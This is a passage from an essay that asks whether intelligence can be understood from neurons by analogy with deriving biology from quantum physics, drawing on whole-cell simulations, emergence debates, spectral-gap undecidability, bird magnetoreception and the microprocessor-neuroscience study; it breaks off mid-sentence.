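Critics reply that fixing the nuclei is physically justified. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the electrons adjust almost at once to wherever the nuclei are. Real molecules are also never isolated, and constant collisions with other molecules tend to leave them in one definite arrangement. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that whatever remains unexplained is the measurement problem, the general puzzle of why quantum systems show definite outcomes. If so, the remaining difficulty isn't specific to chemistry.

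A calculation from 2011 also supports the critics. Edit Mátyus and colleagues solved the Schrödinger equation for systems of three charged particles, two of them alike, without fixing any in place. When the two like particles were light, as in a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, the result looked like an atom. When they were heavy, as in two protons sharing one electron, they kept a definite distance from each other, as they do in a molecule. The calculation had produced something like molecular structure without assuming it.

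The critics seem to be right that physics allows for molecular shapes. Woolley's observation still matters in practice, because the equation has solutions for both ethanol and dimethyl ether. A chemist has to specify which one is in the flask, and that depends on how it was made.

### Folding proteins

The next step up is large molecules. FQXi's *How Quantum is Life?*, an essay from a 2025 contest, describes the usual practice of using a detailed model's results to set the constants in a coarser one. For proteins, the coarser model treats atoms as charged balls and their bonds as springs, and moves the atoms by Newton's laws. Researchers take the springs' stiffness and the other constants partly from quantum calculations and partly from experiments.

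A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself in a test tube, so the sequence of the chain must largely determine the shape. In 2011 David Shaw's group simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, the largest with 80 amino acids, on a supercomputer built for the purpose. The simulated chains mostly folded into the right shapes. But each step of such a simulation covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, and many proteins are larger and fold more slowly than these 12.

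DeepMind's AlphaFold got much further by a different route. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined, and it compared each new protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably touching in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. AlphaFold therefore relies on decades of laboratory work and on the results of evolution, neither of which a purely physical derivation would use.

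### Simulating a whole cell

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first computer model to include nearly all the molecules of a living organism. They modeled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects people and has only 525 genes. According to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the model has almost 3,000 pages of code and 1,900 parameters, which the team collected from more than 900 publications.

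The team divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modeled each with whatever mathematics suited it. For each second of the cell's life, the computer ran the 28 submodels separately and then combined their results in 16 shared sets of variables, including the number of copies of each protein. Simulating one cell took about a day on a single processor core, according to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*. The metabolism submodel used flux balance analysis, which usually assumes that a cell's reactions run at the rates that let it grow fastest. This assumption about what metabolism is for resembles the assumptions that top-down researchers make about the mind.

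*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. This is a fairly weak test, since a model built from measurements of bacteria should resemble them. In a harder test, Karr's team disabled each gene in turn, and the model correctly predicted in 79% of cases whether the cell needed it. That is only slightly better than the score of about 73% that someone would get by answering "essential" every time, since *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* puts the number of essential genes at 382 of the 525.

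Later models describe an even simpler cell. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) removed genes from another *Mycoplasma* until few nonessential ones remained. The version that modelers use, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes. According to JCVI, a 2022 model of this cell predicted that restoring two genes would shorten the time between divisions by about 13%. When a JCVI scientist put the genes back, the time fell from 120 minutes to 105, or about 12%.

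In March 2026 the same modelers simulated a complete cell cycle in three dimensions. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* describes how the simulated cell copies its DNA, makes proteins, grows and splits in two. Simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, one for copying the chromosome and the other for everything else. On average, the simulated cells finished the cycle within two minutes of the real ones.

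Experiments guided the simulation throughout. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. A follow-up study, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, based its DNA copying speed on measurements in a related species. The main model also uses coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that groups many small states together, so it doesn't track single atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model with far more molecular detail, including 7,193 proteins and 34,693 smaller molecules. The modeled cell has half the usual diameter, and so about an eighth of the volume, and its mixture of molecules comes from measurements.

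So biologists can now predict some of what a very simple cell will do from a description of its chemistry. They have not derived the cell from quantum physics, which contributes at most some of the constants. The description is also still incomplete. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* reports that genes with no assigned function make up 17% of the genome of JCVI-syn3.0, the immediate ancestor of the modeled cell.

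### Why nobody can go straight from atoms to animals

People who use the physics analogy often treat the difficulty as a matter of computing power. That is only part of it.

Simulating a whole cell atom by atom would take an enormous amount of computation. JCVI-syn3A is about 400 nanometers across and contains roughly three billion atoms. Even if we ignored quantum mechanics and moved every atom by Newton's laws in steps of two femtoseconds, one cell cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 10²⁸ updates of single atoms. A computer that made a billion billion of these updates every second, which is faster than any existing machine, would need more than 300 years. Better computers can shorten this time, and so can better approximations, as density functional theory did for molecules.

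Computing power doesn't supply missing facts, however. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters. In most organisms the group TGA means "stop here", but in *Mycoplasma* it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. Chemistry allows both versions, and this bacterium uses the second because of something that happened to its ancestors. A physicist who didn't know which version it uses would simulate the wrong proteins. Biologists can look up the genetic code of a living species, but they can't measure most of what happened over the last four billion years. Even complete knowledge of the early Earth wouldn't be enough, because quantum mechanics gives probabilities, so at best it would yield a vast range of possible histories of life, including ours.

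The remaining obstacle is a lack of concepts. A perfect simulation of every atom in a population of birds would show about as many males hatching as females, but it wouldn't explain why. Ronald Fisher gave the usual explanation in 1930. Every chick has one father and one mother, so if there were three females for every male, the average male would have three times as many offspring as the average female. Parents that produced more sons would then have more grandchildren, and sons would become more common until the advantage disappeared. The same reasoning applies to humans, although birds and humans have different sex chromosomes. To find this explanation, Fisher needed concepts such as "parent" and "offspring", which don't appear in a list of atoms.

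These obstacles call for different remedies, so anyone who applies the analogy to brains should say which of them they have in mind.

### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson, who studied solids and liquids, accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He wrote, "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." He thought each new scale requires new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the basic laws did.

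Anderson's examples came from symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back tens of billions of times a second, so on average the molecule has no top or bottom, as the symmetry of the equations requires. Heavier pyramids flip more slowly. A molecule the size of a sugar stays left-handed or right-handed on any practical timescale, and living things make almost exclusively one kind. The equations are the same for both kinds, apart from a minute effect of the weak nuclear force, so someone who knew only the equations would not expect living things to favor one so strongly. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) extends Anderson's question to how living cells arise from nonliving molecules, and intelligence from neurons that aren't intelligent.

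In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines wrote that we already have a theory of everything for everyday matter, the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei, but that it is nearly useless for predicting what large collections of particles do. They also argued that some behavior doesn't depend on the details. When physicists put a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field and cool it close to absolute zero, its sideways resistance is 25,812.807 ohms divided by a whole number. This holds in different materials, even when they contain impurities. Any calculation that started from the individual atoms would have to make approximations, yet the measured resistance matches this value to better than one part in a billion. Laughlin and Pines concluded that "higher organizing principles" determine such behavior, and that physicists should look for these directly.

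The example supports them only partly. The number 25,812.807 is Planck's constant divided by the square of the electron's charge, and both quantities come from the basic theory. Laughlin himself had used quantum mechanics in 1981 to explain why the details of the material don't affect this value. Physicists found the effect by experiment and hadn't predicted its precision, but they could then explain it from the basic theory.

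The particle physicist Steven Weinberg defended reductionism in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) by asking why a piece of chalk is white. The answer depends on how its molecules absorb light, which in turn depends on their electrons and nuclei. He argued that if we keep asking why, the explanations in every science lead toward the same few physical laws. He didn't expect physicists to do the work of biologists. He also made an exception for facts that depend on historical accidents, such as why particular sea creatures left chalk in particular places.

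The disagreement had practical consequences. Weinberg wanted Congress to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and Anderson testified against it. Congress canceled the project in 1993.

Anderson and Weinberg hardly differed, though, on whether anyone could derive biology from physics. Both thought that the basic laws underlie everything but that nobody could in practice work upward from them to an animal. Weinberg's claim was about where explanations end, which gives a biologist no reason to begin there. For example, chemistry can explain why birds have two parents and inherit their traits, and so why Fisher's argument applies to them, but the argument would be the same if birds had some other chemistry.

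### A question that no algorithm can answer

One result seems to show that some derivations are impossible even in principle. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, studied a square grid of quantum particles in which each particle affects only its neighbors, by the same rule everywhere. For a grid L particles wide, the spectral gap is the difference between the two lowest energies that the system can have:

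Δ(L) = λ₁(L) − λ₀(L)

Whether a system is gapped or gapless depends on what happens to the gap Δ as L grows without limit. A gapped system has a single lowest-energy state, and Δ stays above some fixed positive value on every large enough grid. In a gapless system, the possible energies in the limit form a continuous range starting at the lowest one. The distinction affects how a material behaves near absolute zero.

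Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take the rule for how neighbors interact and always determine whether the system has a gap. They designed a family of rules, one for each whole number n, so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer program running on the input n. A pattern of tiles that never repeats divides the grid into squares of many sizes, and the program runs along an edge of each square, with more room in the larger ones. If the program eventually stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy and the system has a gap; otherwise, it has no gap. An algorithm that could always detect gaps could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

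*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result to particles in a line. The earlier proofs used grids with edges, which can change the gap. To address this, Xu, Schötz and colleagues define the gap for an infinite system with no edges in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026). They give an algorithm that produces better and better upper limits on the gap, but prove that no general algorithm can do the same for lower limits, so no general method can establish that a system has a gap.

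These theorems refute the idea that knowing the laws is always enough to calculate their consequences. They don't show that biology is underivable, because they concern infinite systems and a cell is finite. For a finite grid, a finite table of numbers determines the possible energies, and a computer with enough time and memory could always calculate the gap to any accuracy. The exponential wall makes the time and memory needed impractically large, but the calculation is still possible in principle. The theorems also rule out a single method that works for every system, while a biologist needs only a method that works for cells. Finally, they concern the lowest-energy states of matter, whereas a living cell is warm and constantly uses energy.

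The result also applies in part to finite systems, because some of the grids that Cubitt and colleagues constructed look gapless at every size up to some threshold and then suddenly develop a gap. No algorithm can compute the threshold in general. A scientist who studied only small samples of such a material would be wrong about large ones. But Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as "highly artificial", and they don't know whether more natural ones behave this way.

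## Whether the physics analogy fits neurons and intelligence

People who compare the bottom-up approach to deriving biology from quantum physics usually do it in a sentence and leave the steps to the listener. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Neurons stand to intelligence as quantum physics stands to biology.
2. Biologists didn't learn how living things work by deriving it from quantum physics, and couldn't have.
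3. What is true of one pair is true of the other.
4. So researchers won't learn how intelligence works from neurons.

The premise about biology is true, even for the simplest cells. The argument therefore depends on whether neurons relate to intelligence as physics relates to biology. The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. Biologists failed to derive biology from physics, but the conclusion is that nobody will learn much about intelligence from neurons.

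The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He argued that the Turing formalism, the mathematical account of what any computer can do, doesn't solve the problem of building a mind "any more than quantum electrodynamics tells us how to build a bicycle". Bicycles consist of atoms, but a builder has to know which atoms to use and where to put them. He then applied the point to neurons. People used to advertise neural networks as having the parallel architecture of the human brain, and he replied that they had, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

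This claim is narrower than the numbered argument. Yudkowsky's objection was that the bare fact that neurons produce intelligence explains nothing, which is true. But a connectome begins to supply the neural equivalent of "which atoms, and where," so the bicycle example is no reason to avoid studying neurons in detail.

Yudkowsky also blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. That claim has held up less well, because the AI systems of 2026 came largely from applying a few general training methods at enormous scale. What those systems learned is very complicated, however, which fits his view.

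### Computation, history and concepts

Biologists can't work upward from atoms to animals because the computation is too large, much of life's history is unknown, and physics lacks the necessary concepts. Someone working upward from neurons to the brain might face any of these obstacles.

The analogy is weakest in the amount of computation required. A wave function has to cover every possible arrangement of the electrons, whereas a simulation of neurons only has to track the network's current state. For leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, that state consists of one voltage per cell and one strength per synapse. Doubling the number of cells, with the same number of synapses on each, roughly doubles the computation.

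*Where Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience Meet* (Van der Velde, 2010) describes an IBM simulation of 8 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, with 6,400 synapses each. It took ten seconds to compute one second of activity. In 2020 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion simple neurons, close to the number in the human cerebellum. More realistic neurons require more computation, but the amount still grows in proportion to the number of cells. Brain modelers therefore need a lot of computing power, but they don't face the exponential growth that stopped Dirac's program.

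The analogy fits better on the role of history. Just as a physicist couldn't work out from the laws of physics which genetic code *Mycoplasma* uses, nobody could work out from general facts about neurons that a certain driver left the car in the third row on the left. The wiring of an adult brain depends on evolution, accidents of growth, and what its owner has learned. Without that history, nobody can derive a particular brain from the laws of neurons, but the brain's present structure preserves much of it, and researchers can try to read that structure as biologists read a genetic code.

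The analogy also holds fairly well for concepts. A list of voltages contains no goals or beliefs, just as a list of atoms contains no parents or offspring. Someone who watched a perfect simulation of a driver's brain would still need the idea of competing memories to explain why the driver walked on Wednesday to the space where they had parked on Tuesday.

Neurons are much closer to intelligence than atoms are to a beetle. A neuron that adds up its inputs is already doing a simple kind of information processing. The firing of a place cell even carries information about where the animal is in its environment, and it's hard to think of anything similar for a single carbon atom in a beetle's leg.

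Some neurons may do more than add up their inputs. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* cites evidence that one cell can solve the XOR problem, which requires it to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is active. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can't do this with two excitatory inputs, because if either one takes it past the threshold, both together will too. In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues recorded from human cortical neurons whose branches responded most strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. Their model showed that a cell with such branches could solve the problem.

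Fewer levels also separate neurons from thought than electrons from a beetle. Molecules, cells, tissues and organs lie between electrons and a beetle, while circuits, brain regions and perhaps columns lie between neurons and thought. The numbers are smaller too, since a human body has around 10²⁸ atoms but a brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. This is encouraging, although the crab's stomach circuit shows that having few neurons to study doesn't guarantee we'll understand how they work together.

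The physics analogy correctly implies that general facts about neurons won't yield a theory of intelligence by calculation alone. But it exaggerates the distance between neurons and intelligence. It also suggests that the computation needed to simulate a brain would grow explosively, which it wouldn't, at least if neurons can be treated without quantum mechanics.

### A bird with a quantum compass

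Heninger (2023) questions that last condition in *Whole Bird Emulation Requires Quantum Mechanics*, a blog post that opens with the note "Written for engagement". Migrating birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field, probably with proteins in their eyes called cryptochromes. When light hits one of these proteins, an electron jumps from one molecule to another, leaving behind the electron it was paired with. Electrons have a property called spin. The spins of these two start out opposite but can become parallel, and the magnetic field changes how often this happens. Opposite and parallel spins lead to different chemical products, so cells in the retina can sense the field from the balance between them.

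The theory predicted that weak, rapidly oscillating magnetic fields would also disturb the spins, and Heninger reports that such fields do disrupt birds' navigation. Scientific American's *How Migrating Birds Use Quantum Effects to Navigate* presents further evidence for the theory, but the mechanism isn't settled. The University of Oldenburg's *Quantum Birds* describes more than 15 research groups still investigating it, with a protein called cryptochrome 4 as the main candidate.

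Heninger infers that at least part of an emulated bird would need a quantum calculation, and that other parts may too. Biologists would find the simplest quantum effects first, so they could easily have missed more complicated ones. In a comment on the AI Impacts blog, Heninger adds that the brain is "wildly simpler" than an arbitrary quantum system with the same number of atoms, but that even a small amount of real quantum complexity could make the calculation impractical.

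The inference assumes that an emulation has to reproduce the mechanism and not just its effect. A reader replied to Heninger that one could simply insert a compass. Heninger had already conceded much the same thing, that once someone has calculated how the products vary with the field, modeling the rest of the bird probably doesn't require quantum mechanics. A small table of numbers could then replace the electrons. Modelers routinely make such substitutions. Every chemical bond in a neuron depends on quantum mechanics, but the Hodgkin–Huxley equations summarize the result in a few measured constants.

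AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* raises a more worrying objection. Computer engineers work hard to keep each bit at 0 or 1, whatever its atoms are doing. Brains have no such protection, so tiny random fluctuations can grow until they affect behavior, and the post concludes that emulating a brain on an ordinary computer seems impossible. This would be a problem for predicting exactly what one person will do, but it matters less for intelligence. A weather model can produce realistic storms even though it can't forecast the rain a month ahead. Similarly, if random fluctuations can change what a brain does, two perfect copies of it would also come to behave differently, but neither would become less intelligent as a result.

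### Mendel's peas

Genetics may be a better comparison than quantum physics, because geneticists began at the top and reached the bottom later.

Gregor Mendel crossed peas that had round seeds with peas that had wrinkled ones. All the offspring were round. When he let these plants fertilize themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, which is close to three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two "factors" for seed shape, passes on one of them at random, and has wrinkled seeds only if both factors are the wrinkled kind. The chance of that is a half times a half, or one in four. Mendel published this in 1866 without knowing what a factor was made of.

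In 1990 Madan Bhattacharyya, Cathie Martin and colleagues found the physical cause of wrinkling in peas. In wrinkled peas, an extra stretch of DNA interrupts the gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. The seed ends up with less starch and more sugar, takes in more water while it grows, and shrivels when it dries. One working copy of the gene makes enough of the enzyme, which explains why a single wrinkled factor has no visible effect, a pattern Mendel could only describe.

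Later research also corrected Mendel's view that different traits are inherited independently. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Molecular biologists then found that one gene can produce several proteins, so the word "gene" no longer means quite what it once did. But the molecular account didn't make the older one useless. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that the best explanation of why many genes are inherited independently is that chromosomes pair up and separate when cells make eggs and sperm. He thought that listing the molecules that pull the chromosomes apart added little.

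If memory and planning are like Mendel's factors, the top-down approach can find them and the bottom-up approach can explain and correct them, which is roughly what Churchland meant by co-evolution. But Mendel worked with traits that one gene largely controls. Human height depends on many genes, and in 2022 geneticists linked about 12,000 places in the genome to it. General intelligence could easily turn out to be more like height, with no small set of factors for psychologists to discover first.

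### Copying a brain, and learning from one

The physics analogy is an argument about derivation, and some uses of neurons don't involve deriving anything.

Biologists have already copied a genome in a way comparable to brain emulation. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute took a bacterium's DNA sequence from a computer file, built all 1.1 million letters from chemicals, and put the result into a cell of a related species. The cell began to grow and divide as the copied species, although nobody knew what many of the genes did. An earlier attempt had failed because a single letter was missing from an essential gene.

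The JCVI team copied a bacterium's genome without deriving the bacterium from quantum physics. The case is only partly reassuring for people trying to emulate brains, because the team could read every letter of the original genome and had a living cell to put the copy in. Brain emulators have neither advantage yet. But these are problems of measurement and engineering, and they don't arise from the impossibility of deriving biology from physics.

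Facts about neurons can also help test theories of learning and perception. The dopamine recordings supported one theory of learning, and the slowness of neurons rules out some theories of perception. Physics has long provided similar evidence for biology, though some of it was wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was probably about 100 million years old. This worried Darwin, who thought evolution needed longer. Thomson had wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, and measurements of radioactive decay later gave an age of about 4.5 billion years. Physicists therefore supplied evidence against Darwin's timescale, and later much better evidence for it, although they had not derived any species from the laws of physics.

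A defender of the physics analogy could reply that it was only about derivation. Its conclusion should then be that researchers won't derive a theory of intelligence from neurons alone, and most people who study neurons would agree.

### Feathers, planets and pistons

Other comparisons are popular too, and each of them takes for granted something about intelligence that researchers still dispute.

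Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, since the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He made a similar point about a bottle of gas. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for every particle, and try only to show that this description is consistent with a description of the particles. Rao applies the flight comparison to AI in *The Physics of Intelligence*, arguing that a physics of intelligence would be no more about silicon or neurotransmitters than the physics of flight is about aluminum or feathers.

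The physics analogy assumes that a fairly compact theory applies to anything that thinks, as aerodynamics applies to anything that flies. Such a theory might exist. Anderson's account of forgetting, for example, would apply to any system that has to find useful facts quickly. But Sutton, like Lillicrap and Kording, expects much of what a mind contains to have no short description. The satirist Guzey mocks another weakness in the comparison by calling birds the only "general flight" machines. Planes can't do most of what birds do, such as catching a goat and throwing it off a cliff. We count planes as a success because we picked out one thing that birds do, staying in the air, and it's less obvious what to pick out for intelligence.

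The history of flight doesn't quite support Marr either. Watching birds helped give Wilbur Wright the idea of twisting a glider's wings to keep it balanced. In 1901 he and his brother Orville tested some 200 small wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design their airplane. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working out the modern mathematical theory of lift in the same decade, but the Wrights flew in 1903 without it. Marr was writing about understanding, which does require the theory. But a bit of imitation and a lot of testing were enough to build an airplane, and AI developed in roughly the same way.

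Van der Velde compares the study of intelligence with the study of matter. A finished account of the physical world would begin with elementary particles and end with galaxies, but physicists began with the solar system, and the laws they found there helped them study smaller things. He objects that a purely bottom-up program "confuses the nature of understanding with the way to achieve understanding", which seems to me the best short statement of what is wrong with it.

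He doesn't recommend working only from the top, though. Linguists, for example, can set conditions that a theory of neurons has to meet. In "The little star is beside the big star", the word "star" appears twice. If the brain represents "star" with one group of cells and links it to the cells for both "little" and "big", it represents a single star that is both little and big, which isn't what the sentence means. A neural theory of language has to avoid this, and someone who recorded from neurons without thinking about sentences might never notice the problem.

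The solar system was an unusually easy place to start looking for physical laws. The Sun has more than 99.8% of the mass, the planets hardly disturb one another, and there is almost no friction, so Kepler could find simple laws in the observations. Physicists might have taken much longer to find Newton's laws if they had had to start with waterfalls. The laws of planetary motion also failed inside the atom. By the physics of 1900, an electron that circled a nucleus like a planet would lose its energy and fall in almost instantly. Van der Velde's comparison therefore assumes that human thought has regularities as simple as those of planetary orbits, and that they will still be a good guide at the level of neurons.

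In an interview with Turello (2015), *Brain, Mind, and Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle suggested that treating the neuron as the brain's basic working unit might be like treating the molecule as the basic working unit of a car, which would be "a horrendous mistake". In the same answer he called brain research the right route, though people quote the comparison against the bottom-up approach. He was talking about consciousness, and he worried that neuroscientists might have picked a unit of the wrong size. In *The Problem of Consciousness* he suggests that the right unit could be a column or a whole array of neurons. *The Mystery of Consciousness* (Searle, 1995) notes that the physicist Roger Penrose thinks neurons are too big to be the unit, while the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman thinks they are too small.

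Searle (1998) also used a car to defend explanations from below. A mechanic explains an engine by its pistons, and a chemist can use the behavior of their molecules to explain why the pistons are solid. The pistons remain relevant, and the chemist's explanation shows why they work and why one can make them out of steel but not butter.

Comparing the brain to a car assumes that the brain has something like pistons and that neuroscientists only need to find the right size of part. A car has pistons because engineers designed it from separate parts with separate jobs. Evolution need not produce such separate parts, and a neuron can belong to several circuits at once. Galois's post calls for theories at a middle scale, between single neurons and whole brain regions, but there may be no single right scale.

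### Measuring which level explains best

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle such questions by calculation. In 2013 he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can capture its causes and effects better than a detailed one. They called this causal emergence.

Their measure, effective information, comes from an imaginary experiment. Someone puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and watches which state comes next. Effective information is the amount that the choice of starting state reveals, on average, about the next state:

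EI = H(next) − H(next | start)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(next) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know the starting state, and H(next | start) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. From D, it always stays in D. If the experimenter chooses the starting states equally often, the four next states are also equally common, so H(next) is 2 bits. Someone who knows that the system started in A, B or C still can't tell which of the three comes next, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Someone who knows that it started in D has no uncertainty. The average is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so

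EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Grouping A, B and C into a single state X gives a system with two states, X and D, each of which always leads to itself. H(next) is 1 bit and the current state leaves no uncertainty about the next, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one because it leaves out distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

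Critics object that the gain comes from the choice of starting states. The system starts in D a quarter of the time in the detailed experiment, but half the time in the coarse one. If the detailed experiment used the coarse proportions, with D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, H(next) would be about 1.79 bits and the remaining uncertainty 0.79 bits, so the detailed description would also score 1 bit. In general, grouping states can never increase the information when both descriptions use the same proportions. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that the equal weighting comes from outside the system, and that averaging over grouped states also makes it unclear what an intervention on a group is supposed to do.

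Hoel partly anticipated this objection in 2017, when he compared a system to a noisy telephone line, which carries more information if the sender chooses signals that the noise doesn't confuse. Choosing a coarse description is like choosing better signals, but the line's capacity still limits how much information gets through. This is a sensible defense, but it makes causal emergence sound more like a good way to describe large systems than a new power they have.

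In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel revised the theory. The new score combines how reliably each state leads to a particular next state with how well different states lead to different ones, both measured relative to the maximum possible for that number of states. If the two are weighted equally, the score is the effective information divided by its maximum. The detailed description above has effective information of 0.81 out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.41. Merging only A and B raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Each scale's contribution is now the amount it adds to the previous score, whereas the earlier theory selected a single best scale. Here the detailed description contributes 0.41, the intermediate one 0.17 and the coarsest 0.42.

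The revision partly answers the critics. With the proportions that removed the gain before, the detailed description scores 1 bit out of a possible 2, or 0.5, which is still below the coarse description's score of 1. But the difference now comes from dividing by the number of bits the states could have carried, which lowers the score of a description that makes useless distinctions. That is a good reason to prefer the coarse description, but it doesn't show that the groups cause anything their members don't.

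Applied to brains, a measure like this could in principle replace arguments about feathers and pistons. But calculating it requires the probability of moving from every brain state to every other, and even 300 neurons that are each either on or off have about 10⁹⁰ states. Researchers can therefore calculate it only for small systems or heavily simplified models. Even if they could calculate it for a whole brain, it might assign the most credit to groups of cells that match neither single neurons nor any cognitive function psychologists would recognize.

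## Whether complete knowledge of the parts explains the whole

Nobody has a complete list of the human brain's parts, so nobody can check how much one would explain. Researchers have complete or nearly complete lists for some smaller information-processing systems, including an old computer chip, the nervous systems of a worm and a fly, and artificial neural networks. The bottom-up approach should work on these systems if it works anywhere.

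### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They chose a chip because engineers know exactly how it works, so anyone can check the conclusions. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, carries it out, and fetches the next. Other people had already photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) connect. Their simulation of the chip runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviors of an animal.

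In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. In some of these cases only Donkey Kong stopped, and a neuroscientist who found a cell like that in a brain might be tempted to call it a Donkey Kong cell.

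But no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each one helps with some small, general operation. Suppose one of them handles the carry from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth. The chip needs it to add 15 and 1 but not to add 5 and 2. If Donkey Kong is the only game of the three that does a sum that needs this carry while starting up, it is the only one that fails without the transistor, but a fourth game might fail too. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing could also matter later in a game, since the simulation was too slow for anyone to play past the start.

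The idea goes back to a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who in 2002 imagined colleagues trying to understand radios by buying many identical ones, shooting them with metal particles and noting which damaged parts go with which faults. Rival laboratories argue over which of two antennas matters, until someone finds the switch between AM and FM. Lazebnik thought that you understand a radio when you can fix it, and that biologists needed something like an engineer's circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording had a complete circuit diagram and still made little progress, because the methods they were testing can't explain what a circuit does from its diagram.

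Some of those methods gave results that looked like discoveries. Neuroscientists often ask what a cell responds to, and when Jonas and Kording asked this of transistors, they found a few whose switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five they show was directly involved in setting that brightness. When they averaged the activity over a region of the chip, it looked much like a recording from a patch of brain, including rhythms that differed between regions, but in the chip these rhythms are side effects of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly detected that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, another such store. When the chip was running Pitfall, the test missed the equally real influence of the accumulator on the registers.

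The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, both of which are important to how the chip works. The method found them without help, but Jonas and Kording could recognize them only because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison, and brain researchers have no such list.

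Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that a good experimenter wouldn't study a chip by running Donkey Kong. They write that the damage experiments could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they doubt that neuroscientists can isolate one operation in a brain, where even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement. This seems too pessimistic, because the rats' second swim of the day isolated one-trial memory fairly well. However, the experimenters who designed that test already had an idea of what the rats were doing. Similarly, Jonas and Kording say a researcher could perhaps find the chip's adder, but only by first understanding binary numbers and then controlling the input to one region. Their study is therefore good evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis, but weaker evidence against studying the parts.

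A chip and a brain also differ in where they store information. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game cartridge, so someone could understand the 6502 perfectly and know nothing about the game. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its own synapses, so complete knowledge of its parts would include that learning, though not in a form anyone could easily read.

### Many ways to make one rhythm

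Nervous systems differ from one individual to the next, whereas every working 6502 microprocessor follows the same plan. The best evidence on how much this variation matters comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts in a fixed order.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, and ran every combination:

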